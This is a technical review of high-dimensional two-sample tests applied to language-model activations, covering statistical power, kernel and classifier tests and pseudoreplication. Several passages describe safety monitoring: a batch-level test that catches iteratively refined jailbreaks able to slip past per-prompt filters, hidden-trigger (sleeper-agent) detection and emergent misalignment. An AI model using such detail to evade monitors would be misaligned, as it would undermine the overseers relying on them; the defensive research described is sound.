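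The simulations used 50 projections, 100 to 2,000 dimensions, and group sizes from 10 to 100. With a target of 5%, the false-positive rate was between 4.2% and 8.7% on Gaussian data and between 2.2% and 5.9% on heavy-tailed data. In some of these simulations, every pair of coordinates was equally correlated, so the largest eigenvalue grew with the number of dimensions. This violated the theory's condition but had little effect on the false-positive rate. A second version of the test adds a check for large differences in single coordinates. With 15 items per group, its false-positive rate was 18% to 21% on Gaussian data, so it is unsuitable for small samples.

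Ouyang and colleagues also drew repeated subsamples from two groups of breast cancer patients, with good and poor prognoses, measured on 2,905 genomic features. With subsamples of 20 and 15 patients, the combined test detected a difference 55.0% of the time and a single-projection test 21.6%. Bai and Saranadasa's test, which uses the distance between centroids without any projection, detected one 54.6% of the time, so combining projections mostly recovered the power lost by using a single projection.

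### Learning the direction from part of the sample

A researcher without outside data can use some of the items to find a direction and the rest to test it. In the 20-against-20 example, suppose 10 items per group are used to learn the direction, which is simply the difference between their centroids. Each coordinate of this difference has an error variance of 1/10 + 1/10 = 0.2. Over 4,096 coordinates the errors add up to a squared length of about 819, and the shift adds 4. The learned direction therefore has a length of √823 ≈ 28.7, of which only 2 points along the true shift:

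cosine ≈ 2 / 28.7 ≈ 0.07

Along the learned direction, the two groups of remaining items differ on average by 2 × 0.07 = 0.14 standard deviations. The standard error with 10 items per group is 0.45, so a one-sided test has power of about 9%. The learned direction and the random projection both keep about 0.5% of the squared shift, but the learned direction gives more power because that 0.5% is in one dimension instead of spread over 19.

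For m₁ training items per group, with unit variances, the cosine is roughly

‖δ‖ / √(‖δ‖² + 2d/m₁)

When d is large, splitting the sample evenly makes the signal smaller than that of the centroid distance by a factor of √2, so reaching 80% power in the example takes about 160 items per group instead of 112. Training on outside data would leave all 20 items per group for the test. With 700 training items per group from another source that shows the same shift, the formula gives a cosine of 0.5 and a power of 87%.

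A more sophisticated way of learning the direction can't fix this unless it uses new information. If a test treats all directions alike, rotating the data doesn't change its power, so its power for the shift in the example must equal its average power over shifts of length 2 in all directions. When all variances equal 1, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the classical result on the most powerful tests, implies that the centroid distance gives the highest such average. Power is therefore limited to 11% for Gaussian random projections, principal components and directions learned from centroids, however a researcher combines them. The largest-coordinate test reaches 97% because it is most sensitive to shifts in a single coordinate, like the one in this example.

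Hu and Lin (2026), in *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests*, also rely on the difference between groups being sparse. They use half the sample to find up to ten directions along which the groups differ most, with a penalty that favours directions with few coordinates. They then train a small neural network on the projected items to give higher values to one group, and compare the two groups' average outputs on the other half of the sample.

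In one of Hu and Lin's simulations, the shift was 0.64 standard deviations in the first coordinate and shrank quickly over the following ones. With 250 items per group, their test had 91% power at d = 60, 83% at d = 200 and 68% at d = 500. Over the same range, the power of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of pairs of items within and between groups, fell from 91% to 34%. When Hu and Lin replaced the penalty with a strict limit on the number of coordinates, the power at d = 500 rose to 93%. However, these samples are more than ten times larger than those in the example, and the simulated shift was concentrated in a few coordinates, as the test assumes. The test would help much less with a shift spread over thousands of coordinates.

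The result of a single split also depends partly on chance. Hu and Lin found that combining p-values from several random splits raised the power, though using more than five added little. An even split between learning and testing worked best overall.

### Testing a direction on the items that chose it

Learning and testing a direction on the same items invalidates an ordinary t-test. Suppose there is no shift in the example and a researcher projects all 40 items onto the difference between the two group centroids. The projected group means lie ‖x̄ − ȳ‖ ≈ 20.2 apart, while the standard error for a direction fixed in advance would be 0.32. The result looks like a shift of 64 standard errors, the square root of the 4,096 dimensions. This happens in practically every sample because the researcher chose the direction to make the difference large.

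If the direction was fitted to the original labels, shuffling the labels without refitting it doesn't correct the test. The original labels will separate the projected activations far better than any shuffled ones, so the p-value will almost always be the smallest possible.

Trained classifiers have the same problem. In *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2013) drew two groups of 50 items from the same Gaussian distribution in 1,000 dimensions. When they trained a linear classifier similar to a support vector machine and projected the groups onto its direction, the groups were clearly separated. In high dimensions, some directions even produce data piling, which *diproperm* (2020), a paper on software for this test, defines as many items landing on the same point. If every item in a group lands on the same point, the spread within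 the group is zero and the t-statistic is infinite.

In Wei and colleagues' solution, called DiProPerm, the researcher trains a new classifier on each shuffle of the labels, projects the items onto its direction, and computes the same statistic. In the Gaussian example, the shuffled labels produced separations as large as the original labels did, so the test correctly found no shift. If the two distributions are identical, the false-positive rate is correct for any classifier and any statistic.

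This approach uses every item both to choose the direction and to test for a shift, so neither step loses data to splitting. The simplest version projects onto the centroid difference and uses the difference in projected means as the statistic, which equals ‖x̄ − ȳ‖. Its power in the example is 11%, slightly higher than the 9% from splitting.

The choice of statistic affects what a positive result means. Wei and colleagues compared 50 Gaussian items with 50 items from a heavier-tailed distribution with the same mean. The test based on the difference in means was not significant, but the same test with a t-statistic was. Shuffling mixes items with different spreads, which increases the variance along the direction relearned after each shuffle and makes the shuffled t-statistics too small. The difference in means, with groups of equal size, is therefore the better choice for testing only for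 a shift in the mean. Wei and colleagues prove that this version is valid for Gaussian data even if the two groups have different covariance matrices.

### Comparisons on real data

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran an early and broad comparison of these options. They used two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects and animals). They added noise to the test images, rotated or shifted them, removed part of one class, or made tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. The changes affected 10%, 50% or all of the images.

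They compared the changed images with unchanged ones using several representations. Principal components, random projections and autoencoders (networks that compress an image and reconstruct it) each reduced an image to 32 numbers. Another representation was the ten class probabilities from a classifier trained on the original images. They tested every number in each representation separately, with a Bonferroni correction. They also trained a domain classifier on half the data to tell changed images from unchanged ones, and checked its accuracy on the other half. The table shows how often each method detected a shift, averaged over all types of change.

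| Representation | 20 test images | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 15% | 36% | 54% |
| Principal components | 15% | 36% | 54% |
| Random projection | 15% | 27% | 55% |
| Trained autoencoder | 23% | 38% | 55% |
| Class probabilities | 28% | 47% | 70% |
| Domain classifier | 3% | 21% | 51% |

The ranking of the methods matches the calculations for the example fairly well. The class probabilities, a projection fixed in advance by training on at least 40,000 labelled images, did best at every sample size shown. The domain classifier, which had to learn from the sample being tested, did worst. Principal components were no better than raw pixels. Even the best method's detection rate depended heavily on the size of the change. With 20 images, it detected 54% of large changes, 21% of medium ones and none of the small ones.

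These averages come from only five random splits of the data, so differences of a few points mean little. The ranking also depends on the test. When Rabanser and colleagues applied MMD to each representation as a whole, an autoencoder with random, untrained weights did best, and with 20 images the class probabilities detected only 20% of shifts. They also point out that any reduction can hide a shift, since one can easily construct a change in the images that leaves the reduced numbers the same.

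More recent results on language models also favour directions learned from large labelled sets. For example, a linear classifier far outperformed the Mahalanobis distance in the safety experiments of Chen, Kur and colleagues. The linear classifiers in Agarwal's *PoolBench* were much weaker, with the best averaging an AUROC of 0.78, which corresponds to a shift of 1.1 standard deviations if the scores are roughly Gaussian.

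Even a classifier that weak would be useful for comparing groups. If all 20 texts in one group expressed the concept and none of the 20 in the other did, a t-test on the classifier's scores would have a power of about 92%. If only half the texts in the first group expressed it, the power would fall to about 35%. Both figures assume the classifier works as well on the new texts as on the benchmark passages. They also assume the groups don't differ in anything else the classifier responds to, such as the bullet points that misled Zhu and colleagues in their pilot.

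## Do kernel, neighbour and classifier tests escape the limit?

Kernel, neighbour and classifier tests can detect changes in spread or shape that leave the mean unchanged. When only the mean shifts, they do no better than a test of the distance between centroids. In the 20-against-20 example, kernel tests have the same 11% power, and neighbour and classifier tests have less.

### Energy distance and MMD

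The energy distance compares pairs of items from different groups with pairs from the same group:

2 E‖x − y‖ − E‖x − x′‖ − E‖y − y′‖

Here E is an average over the distributions, x and x′ are independent items from the first group, and y and y′ are independent items from the second. The result is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

Suppose activations are one-dimensional. Normal prompts always give 0, and prompts with a hidden trigger give +2 or −2 with equal probability, so both groups have a mean of 0. The activations of a normal and a triggered prompt are 2 apart, those of two normal prompts are 0 apart, and those of two triggered prompts are either 0 or 4 apart, averaging 2. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 2 − 0 − 2 = 2, so it detects the change. With squared distances, the result would be 2 × 4 − 0 − 8 = 0, because this version depends only on the difference in means.

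Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses similarities instead of distances. A function called a kernel computes the similarity of two items, and the most common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / (2γ²))

Identical items have a similarity of 1, and the bandwidth γ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. The unbiased estimate of the squared MMD is

average of k(x_i, x_j) + average of k(y_i, y_j) − 2 × average of k(x_i, y_j)

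where the first two averages run only over pairs of different items. Replacing k(a, b) with the product a · b gives Chen and Qin's statistic, so their test of means is an MMD test with the simplest possible kernel. The energy distance is also a form of MMD, as Chakraborty and Zhang explain in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019), because every suitable distance has a matching kernel.

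### Accurate estimates, weak tests

Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) argue in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that kernel tests aren't guaranteed to have power in high dimensions, even though the error in estimating the MMD provably shrinks as the sample grows, at a rate that doesn't depend on d. That rate is one reason kernel tests have a reputation for working well in high dimensions, but a test has to distinguish the MMD from zero, and the true MMD may be much smaller than even a small error.

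Researchers usually set γ to the median distance between pairs of items, which is about 90 in the 20-against-20 example. With that bandwidth, the shift produces a squared MMD of about 0.0003. The estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.0007, which is tiny compared with the maximum similarity of 1 but more than twice the effect of the shift.

Reddi and colleagues also attribute some of the confusion to how simulations add dimensions. In one paper on MMD, the statistician Arthur Gretton and colleagues shifted every coordinate by the same amount, and power barely fell as d grew. Power fell quickly when they shifted only one coordinate in another paper.

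To avoid this, Reddi and colleagues compare dimensions using "fair" alternatives, which keep the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence constant. This divergence measures how much evidence one item provides, on average, about which of two known distributions it came from. For Gaussian groups with variance 1 in every direction, it equals ‖δ‖²/2. A shift of length 2 in one coordinate therefore has a KL divergence of 2 whatever the width of the model, so the 20-against-20 example is fair. Shifting every coordinate by the same fixed amount makes the KL divergence grow in proportion to d, which makes the problem easier.

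In their simulations with fair alternatives, the power of MMD fell with d at every bandwidth they tried. The decline is polynomial, so power falls gradually. With 20 items per group and a shift of length 2, the power formula from the section on centroid distances gives 55% at d = 256, 22% at d = 1,024 and 11% at d = 4,096.

Reddi and colleagues explain the loss by showing that the true squared MMD shrinks in proportion to 1/d at the median bandwidth. This explains the loss only because the noise in the estimate shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√d. Their paper leaves a formal proof to future work.

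Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015) prove in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* that if only the means differ, Gaussian MMD and the energy distance have the same power in large samples as Chen and Qin's test. For MMD, the bandwidth must be at least the median distance between points, and increasing it further does not change the power. They call this a "free lunch" because the more general tests can also detect other changes without losing power on mean shifts. Faster versions of these tests skip most of the pairs and have less power, so there is no reason to use them on 40 items.

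### Why kernel tests respond mainly to means and total variance

In the 20-against-20 example, the squared distance between two items averages 8,192 with a standard deviation of only 181. At the median bandwidth, nearly all similarities fall between 0.59 and 0.62. The Gaussian kernel is almost a straight line over that range, so averaging similarities is nearly the same as averaging squared distances, which can only detect a difference in means.

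Chakraborty and Zhang show that in high dimensions, the energy distance can detect only differences in the means and in the total variance. This follows from the concentration of distances. Pairs within the first group all lie about √(2 tr Σ_X) apart, pairs within the second about √(2 tr Σ_Y), and pairs from different groups about

√(tr Σ_X + tr Σ_Y + ‖δ‖²)

If the means and total variances match, these three distances are equal and the energy distance is almost zero. For instance, raising the variance of half the coordinates in the example to 1.5 and lowering the other half to 0.5 would give an energy distance of about 0.0007, well below its sampling noise of about 0.1.

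With a small sample, MMD and the energy distance have little power to detect even a change in total variance. If every coordinate's variance rises by 10% in one group and the means stay equal, both tests would have a power of about 13% with 20 items per group. The two groups' total sample variances would differ by about 14 standard errors, however, so a test that compared them directly would almost always detect the change. MMD and the energy distance have low power here because their signal depends on the square of the change in total variance, which is small when the change is small.

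MMD may work better on real activations, because their effective dimension r is lower and squared distances vary more. At r = 50, the relative spread of squared distances is 20%, compared with 2% in the example. The curvature of the kernel then has more effect, and MMD can detect some changes in the distribution's shape along the directions that dominate the variance.

Several proposed remedies change the kernel, the distance or the way the test combines them:

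- Chakraborty and Zhang divide the coordinates into small groups and measure distances within each group before combining them. In high dimensions, their test can detect any difference in the distribution of a single group of coordinates, but it still adds up noise from all the groups.
- *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) presents a kernel test that matched existing ones on mean shifts and had more power for changes in variance. Its simulations of increasing dimension used samples of 10,000.
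- Lacroix, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Non-asymptotic two-sample kernel testing with the spectrally truncated normalized MMD*, divide the MMD by the variability of the data along each leading direction, which gives a kernel version of Hotelling's T².
- Cai and Hu (2026), in *Approximation Theorems for High-Dimensional Canonical U-Statistics*, analyse tests that compute a separate MMD for each block of coordinates and report the largest. This suits a shift that affects only a few blocks.

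The normalised MMD is hard to use with few items. Its traditional threshold gives the wrong false-positive rate at 50 items per group. Lacroix and colleagues propose a replacement that controlled the rate in their simulations. But with a Gaussian kernel and a 5% false-positive rate, the theorem behind it requires at least 3,900 items per group in the most favourable case.

### When intrinsic dimension matters instead

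Kernel tests can do better if activations lie close to a low-dimensional curved surface, called a manifold. Its intrinsic dimension q is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on it. This can be much smaller than the effective dimension. For example, a curve that winds through many directions still has q = 1.

Cheng and Xie (2021), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data*, prove that the power of a kernel test on such data depends on the intrinsic dimension q and not on the number of coordinates d. They illustrate this with images of a handwritten 8 rotated by different angles. Increasing the resolution adds thousands of pixels, but only the angle still varies, and the test keeps its power.

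Their result requires a bandwidth that shrinks as the sample grows, so that the test compares nearby items. On a standard set of handwritten digits, bandwidths well below the median distance worked better than the median. Ramdas and colleagues find no benefit from changing a bandwidth above the median, but their result is about mean shifts and doesn't cover smaller bandwidths.

Even when the intrinsic dimension q is low, some shifts still need large samples. Cheng and Xie measure a shift by the squared difference between the two probability densities, added up over the surface. For smooth densities, the sample size that guarantees detection is proportional to this measure raised to the power −(2 + q/4). Halving the measure multiplies that sample size by 8 when q = 4 and by 128 when q = 20.

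The theory also requires the noise in activations off the surface to have a standard deviation below about γ/√d in each coordinate, up to a constant factor. In the 20-against-20 example, the standard deviation is 1, so the bandwidth γ would have to be around 64 or more. The median distance is about 90, which leaves little room for a smaller bandwidth. Reddi and colleagues likewise find that the true MMD shrinks exponentially with d when all coordinates are noisy and the bandwidth is too small.

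Other methods can exploit a low intrinsic dimension. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) proves similar results for tests that predict an item's group from its nearest neighbours. If q is unknown, a researcher can try every possible value and correct for the number of tries. *A Manifold Two-Sample Test Study* (2022) questions whether a kernel that treats all directions alike, as in Cheng and Xie's theory, works well in practice. It uses a neural network to adapt the test to the data.

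### Nearest-neighbour tests

A nearest-neighbour test pools both groups and checks how often an item's closest neighbour belongs to its own group. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, count only the items in the reference group whose neighbours are also reference items. (The test can use several neighbours per item, but one is enough to explain it.) With n₁ reference items among n items in total, the expected count without a shift is

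n₁(n₁ − 1) / (n − 1)

which is 9.7 for two groups of 20. The test reports a shift if the count is unusually high.

In the 20-against-20 example, the shift adds only 4 to the squared distance between items from different groups, while these distances vary by more than 100. The expected count rises from 9.7 to about 10.0, with a standard deviation of about 3, so the power is about 6%.

ASK-NN does far better if the new group is more spread out. If every coordinate's variance rises by 10%, the new items move away from everything else, including each other, so almost all 20 reference items have another reference item as their nearest neighbour. The number of such reference items doubles, and the test detects the change almost every time. The older symmetric test does so badly because it also counts the new items whose neighbours are new, and this number falls towards zero, cancelling out the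 increase.

The simulations by Zakharov and colleagues, which used 250 items per group in up to 2,500 dimensions, fit this account. For mean shifts of a fixed length, MMD and Hotelling's T² had the most power. For increases in variance, ASK-NN had the most power, MMD had nearly as much, and the symmetric test lost almost all its power.

However, those simulations only covered cases where the new group was more variable. If fine-tuning reduces the variance by 10%, the reference items' nearest neighbours are mostly new items. The count drops towards zero, and a test for high counts misses the change. A researcher who expects this can swap the roles of the groups, or test for both high and low counts with a threshold that accounts for both.

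Zakharov and colleagues also applied their statistic to hidden states from Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. For each response, they compared the hidden states of the prompt's tokens with those of the response's tokens and used the result as a score for detecting hallucinations, meaning statements that the prompt doesn't support. The table shows the AUROC for three of the methods.

| Model and task | ASK-NN | MMD | Hotelling's T² |
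|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, web questions | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Mistral, news summaries | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Mistral, conversations | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2, web questions | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2, news summaries | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2, conversations | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

ASK-NN beat MMD in five of the six cases, but by 0.03 or less in four of them, and the reported margins of error range from 0.02 to 0.07. The scores measure how well a statistic ranks responses rather than its power, and a statistic can score well even if its false-positive rate is wrong. Treating each token as an independent observation would make that rate wrong, because tokens from the same text depend on each other.

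### Classifier tests

A classifier two-sample test trains a classifier on part of the data to tell the two groups apart, then measures its accuracy on the rest. If there is no shift, the expected accuracy is 50%. With enough data, a flexible classifier can learn almost any difference between the groups, including changes in the shape of the distribution.

With m = 20, an even split leaves 10 items per group for training and 10 per group for testing, or 20 test items in total. To keep the false-positive rate at or below 5%, the test has to require at least 15 correct answers out of 20, because guessing gets 15 or more right about 2% of the time but 14 or more right almost 6% of the time.

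In the 20-against-20 example, a linear classifier that uses the difference between the training centroids would get about 53% of new items right, because its direction is almost entirely noise. It would reach 15 correct answers about 4% of the time. A t-test on the same held-out scores has a power of 9%, so recording only whether each answer is right or wrong loses more than half of the power.

For 80% power, the classifier would need a true accuracy of 80% after training on 10 items per group. In 4,096 equally noisy dimensions, that accuracy requires a shift of about 7 standard deviations, compared with 4.7 for a test based on the distance between centroids.

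Some practitioners use a fixed level of classifier performance instead of a significance threshold. hamel.dev's *Debugging AI With Adversarial Validation*, a guide for developers who fine-tune language models, gives an AUROC of at least 0.60 as an example of sufficient evidence of drift. With 10 held-out items per group, this rule would raise a false alarm about 24% of the time. Reducing that rate to 5% would take about 45 per group.

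### Batches of prompts and samples of model outputs

*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, describes a monitor that applies a two-sample test to hidden states from batches of prompts. It targets attackers who refine a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) over many attempts, because such attacks can evade filters that inspect one prompt at a time. On a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3, the test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests, which the abstract doesn't name. The abstract also doesn't give the batch sizes, so it provides no evidence that a few dozen prompts would be enough.

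Attacks are much harder to detect when they are mixed with harmless prompts. If one prompt in ten is an attack, the batch's mean moves only a tenth as far as in a batch made up entirely of attacks. By the power formula, a test based on centroids would then need about 100 times as many prompts. The new test therefore searches for features of the activations that reveal the attacks. In its results, jailbreaks form two groups in nearly perpendicular directions, one for attacks that place the request inside an elaborate scenario and one for direct requests. A test along a single fixed direction could easily miss one of these groups.

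*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies MMD to a model's outputs to check whether a company that sells access to an open-weight model has altered it, for instance by storing the weights less precisely to save money (quantisation) or by adding a hidden statistical mark to the text (watermarking). For each version of the model, the paper uses an average of 10 completions for each of 25 prompts, or 250 in total. Its kernel counts the positions at which two completions of the same prompt have the same token. With completions of up to 50 tokens, the median power across the alterations was 77.4%.

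The test's kernel counts the positions at which two completions match, which gives up some generality for power. A kernel that only checks whether two completions are identical can in principle detect any difference between models, but a small sample may contain no identical completions. Counting matching positions gives partial credit for similar texts, but it can miss some differences completely. The test's power was also much lower for the mildest form of quantisation, which stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32.

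Companies often return plain text instead of tokens, so Gao and colleagues repeated the test on individual characters. This increased the number of positions from 50 to about 1,000, and the power to detect quantisation and watermarking fell. They attribute the loss to the higher dimension. Misalignment is another likely cause, because replacing one word with a longer one shifts every later character, so identical text after that word no longer matches. The experiment changed dimension and alignment together, so it can't show how much of the loss came from dimension alone.

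Larger differences remained easy to detect. Even with characters, the test detected almost every substitution of one model for another 100% of the time. The exceptions were pairs of Llama models, such as the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, where power was about 75%. The test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services as different from the published weights.

### Matching the test to the shift

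The table compares the tests on two changes, with 20 items per group and 4,096 independent dimensions. The figures are approximate and assume correctly set thresholds.

| Test | Mean shift of length 2 | All variances up 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid distance | 11% | 5% |
| MMD or energy distance | 11% | 13% |
| ASK-NN | 6% | nearly 100% |
| Linear classifier, half the data for training | 4% | 1–2% |
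| Direct comparison of total variance | 5% | nearly 100% |

MMD and the energy distance are reasonable defaults when a researcher doesn't know what kind of change to expect, because they match the centroid distance on mean shifts. They also need as many items as the centroid distance does, about 112 per group for the shift in the example. The experiments of Zakharov and colleagues and of Gao and colleagues used about 250 items per group, so they support using these tests at that size but not at 20 per group.

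ASK-NN is suited to cases where the new group is more spread out than the reference group. By the calculation above, 20 items per group can be enough if the whole distribution widens, although directly comparing total variance is simpler and also detects narrowing. Published evidence for ASK-NN on independent items of known difficulty starts at 250 items per group.

A classifier trained on the sample itself suits complicated shifts and large samples. Rabanser and colleagues trained their domain classifier this way, and it was still weak with 100 test images. With a few dozen items, a classifier is mainly useful if it has already been trained on other data.

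## How many independent observations are there?

The number of independent observations is the number of units a researcher drew separately from the population of interest. These are usually texts or prompts, and sometimes whole training runs. Multiple tokens from one text, repeated answers to one prompt and paraphrases of one document add measurements but not independent observations. The 20-against-20 example assumes 20 independent items per group, and its tests can fail badly if those items come from only five prompts.

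Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

### Tokens of one text

A text of 100 tokens gives 100 hidden states, but they share a topic and a style. Suppose a researcher has m texts of q tokens each, and any two tokens of the same text have a correlation of ρ. The average over all mq tokens is then only as precise as an average over

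mq / (1 + (q − 1)ρ)

independent tokens. This is the effective sample size. With 20 texts, 100 tokens each and ρ = 0.3, the 2,000 tokens carry the information of 2,000 / 30.7 ≈ 65. Longer texts would hardly help, because the effective sample size can't exceed m/ρ, which is 67 here. Doubling the number of texts would double it.

If a t-test along one fixed direction treated all 2,000 tokens as independent, it would understate the standard error by a factor of √30.7 ≈ 5.5, and its false-positive rate would be about 72% instead of the nominal 5%. Mean pooling avoids this by averaging each text's token activations into one vector. These averages are less noisy than single tokens, so 20 texts can be as informative as 65 independent tokens, but the test still has only 20 observations per group.

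For activations, ρ depends on the autocorrelation, which measures how similar two tokens' activations are at a given distance in the text, after subtracting the overall mean. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured it in five language models. In Gemma 2 9B, it levelled off above zero, so even distant tokens were not independent, and this plateau was higher in deeper layers. The plateau remained when they shuffled the tokens within each text, so it reflects what the whole text has in common. The autocorrelation summed over all distances rose with depth in all five models, so extra tokens probably add less information at deeper layers.

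*Priors in Time* (2025) uses the cosine similarity of tokens 5 to 20 positions apart. To estimate ρ for a whole text, a researcher would also need much larger distances to capture the plateau. They should first subtract the overall mean, because any component shared by all activations would otherwise count as correlation.

### Repeated answers and paraphrases

The same formula applies to q answers to each of m prompts. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, gave 12 models ten prompts asking for uses of a plastic bottle, and collected 100 answers per model and prompt. They split the variance in the answers' originality into four parts:

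- 41% came from differences between models.
- 36% came from differences between prompts.
- 12% came from particular models reacting differently to particular prompts.
- 11% came from repeated sampling.

For a single model, the first part drops out and the prompt accounts for about 82% of what remains. So ρ is about 0.82, and 1,000 answers to the ten prompts carry about as much information as 12 independent answers. For the number of ideas per answer, ρ is only about 0.31, and 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 32 independent ones. Activations at the prompt's own tokens are the same on every run apart from rounding differences, so ρ is 1 and repeats add no information.

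Translations and paraphrases of the same item are also not independent observations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examines a mathematics benchmark that has 2,500 questions but only 250 different problems, each translated into several languages. Accounting for the shared problems raised the standard error by a factor of 1.88, so the 2,500 answers carry about as much information as 700 independent ones. On a reading benchmark where many questions share a passage, the factor was 3.05.

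The simplest remedy is to average within each prompt and then compare the prompt averages. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies why fine-tuning on bad advice makes a model misbehave more broadly. Nadaf counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit, which reduces 5,200 answers in one experiment to 8 units. Counting the answers separately would make the estimate look more precise than it is without changing its value, so the mistake is hard to notice.

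Repeats still reduce noise within each prompt. In an example by Miller, where answers are either right or wrong and question difficulty is evenly spread, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of repeats could cut it by more than two thirds.

### Why high dimensions make this worse

Along a single direction, a weak correlation between answers to the same prompt has little effect on the standard error. With four answers per prompt and ρ = 0.01, a standard error that ignores the correlation is only 1.5% too small. But the squared distance between centroids adds up the extra noise from every coordinate.

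Suppose each group in the 20-against-20 example consists of four answers to each of five prompts, with different prompts in the two groups and the same ρ in every coordinate. The correlation increases the noise term by a fraction (q − 1)ρ, while chance normally changes it by only about √(2/r). In standard deviations, the excess is therefore roughly

(q − 1) ρ √(r/2)

With q = 4, r = 4,096 and ρ = 0.01, this is about 1.4. A test that treats the 20 answers as independent would then have a false-positive rate of about 40% instead of 5%. With ρ = 0.05, it would report a nonexistent shift almost every time. A lower effective dimension makes the test less sensitive to this error, but at r = 50 a correlation of 0.1 would still raise the false-positive rate about as much as 0.01 does at r = 4,096.

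A permutation test that shuffles individual answers has the same problem, because it separates answers to the same prompt. The researcher has to shuffle whole prompts, keeping each prompt's answers together. The sleeper-agent study also had four answers per prompt, but it used the same five prompts in both groups, so differences between prompts largely cancel in the comparison of the groups' centroids.

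### The population determines the unit

One hundred answers to the same prompt give 100 independent observations of how a model responds to that prompt, but only one observation of how it responds to prompts of that kind. Haase and colleagues relate this to the "fixed-effect fallacy", the mistake of treating a sample of prompts or answers as if it were the whole population being studied. Their ten prompts are all versions of one task, so their results may not carry over to other creative tasks.

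Claims about models in general need a sample of models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which covers psychological research on language models, gives the example of analysing 1,000 completions from one model as if they came from 1,000 participants. The resulting confidence intervals are too narrow.

Claims about a training method need several training runs. Lazic, Mellor and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication*, describe a similar problem in experiments that treat pregnant rodents. The mothers are the genuine replicates, even if the researchers' hypothesis is about something else. Likewise, a developer fine-tunes a whole model at once. Running 20 prompts through one original and one fine-tuned model can show that these two models differ, but not that the fine-tuning method would have the same effect next time. With m prompts and s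 training runs, the variance of the estimated average effect is roughly

σ²_prompt / m + σ²_run / s

Using more prompts reduces only the first term. When comparing separately trained models, Nadaf adds a term for the variation between training runs, because resampling the prompts can't show how much the result would change with retraining.

A single run per condition gives no estimate of σ²_run. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) uses one run per condition, so it presents its comparisons as descriptive and recommends at least five runs per condition for firm conclusions. Successive steps of one run can't replace separate runs, because each step starts from the result of the one before.

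### Fifteen documents and 84 distances

Vasilenko (2026), in *Identity as Attractor*, tested whether different wordings of an AI agent's identity document produce similar activations. The document is about 600 words long and sets out the agent's priorities, memory and way of reasoning. Vasilenko compared the original and seven paraphrases with seven control documents, which describe other agents such as a financial analyst and a fitness coach. Mean pooling reduced Llama 3.1 8B's activations for each document to one vector of 4,096 numbers.

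Eight identity documents form 28 pairs with each other and 56 pairs with controls. At layer 24, the average cosine distance was 0.0070 between identity documents and 0.0221 between identity documents and controls. A Welch t-test, which doesn't assume equal variances, gave a p-value of 2.8 × 10⁻³⁶.

The Welch test treats the 84 distances as independent, but they come from only 15 documents. Each identity document appears in 14 distances, so one unusual paraphrase would affect all 14. For Gaussian activations with equal covariance, two squared distances that share a document have a correlation of 1/4. Each of the 28 distances shares a document with 12 others, so together they carry the information of

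28 / (1 + 12 × 1/4) = 7

independent distances. If the two groups had the same distribution, the dependence would raise the false-positive rate of a 5% test to roughly 11%. It does far more damage to extremely small p-values, because 15 documents don't contain enough information to support a figure like 10⁻³⁶.

A permutation test on the documents avoids this problem. If all 15 documents are exchangeable, there are 15! / (8! × 7!) = 6,435 equally likely ways to label eight of them as identity documents. The smallest possible exact p-value is therefore 1/6,435, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, which occurs when the real labelling gives the largest difference.

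Vasilenko nevertheless reports permutation p-values below 10⁻⁴, because none of 10,000 shuffles exceeded the observed difference. The paper doesn't specify what the test shuffled. It may have shuffled the 84 distances, which have about 10²² arrangements, and so ignored the dependence again. Or it may have shuffled the documents but counted only differences strictly larger than the observed one, which would have excluded the shuffles that reproduced the real labelling, about 1.6 on average.

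The reported p-values for a later comparison with only three control documents are also below 10⁻⁴. That comparison allows only 165 labellings, so its exact p-value can't be lower than about 0.006. The reported permutation p-values are therefore too small under either explanation. The script permutation_test.py in the project's repository should show which explanation is right.

The separation itself is convincing. At layers 8 and 24, any two identity documents were closer to each other than any identity document was to a control. An exact p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ would still be far below Vasilenko's threshold of 0.0167, which corrects for testing three layers. The result also held on a second model, Gemma 2 9B, although the replication used the same 15 documents.

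The three extra controls copied the identity document's headings, command format and length. On Llama, this closed between a quarter and a third of the gap between the two average distances. In Gemma's deeper layers, copying the structure made no significant difference.

The separation is harder to interpret, because eight wordings of one document should vary less than documents about seven different agents, and this accounts for part of the gap. Vasilenko also reports a distance of 0.0105 between the two centroids at layer 24 of Llama. By a rough calculation from that distance, a little over half of the gap comes from a difference in means and the rest from the greater spread of the controls.

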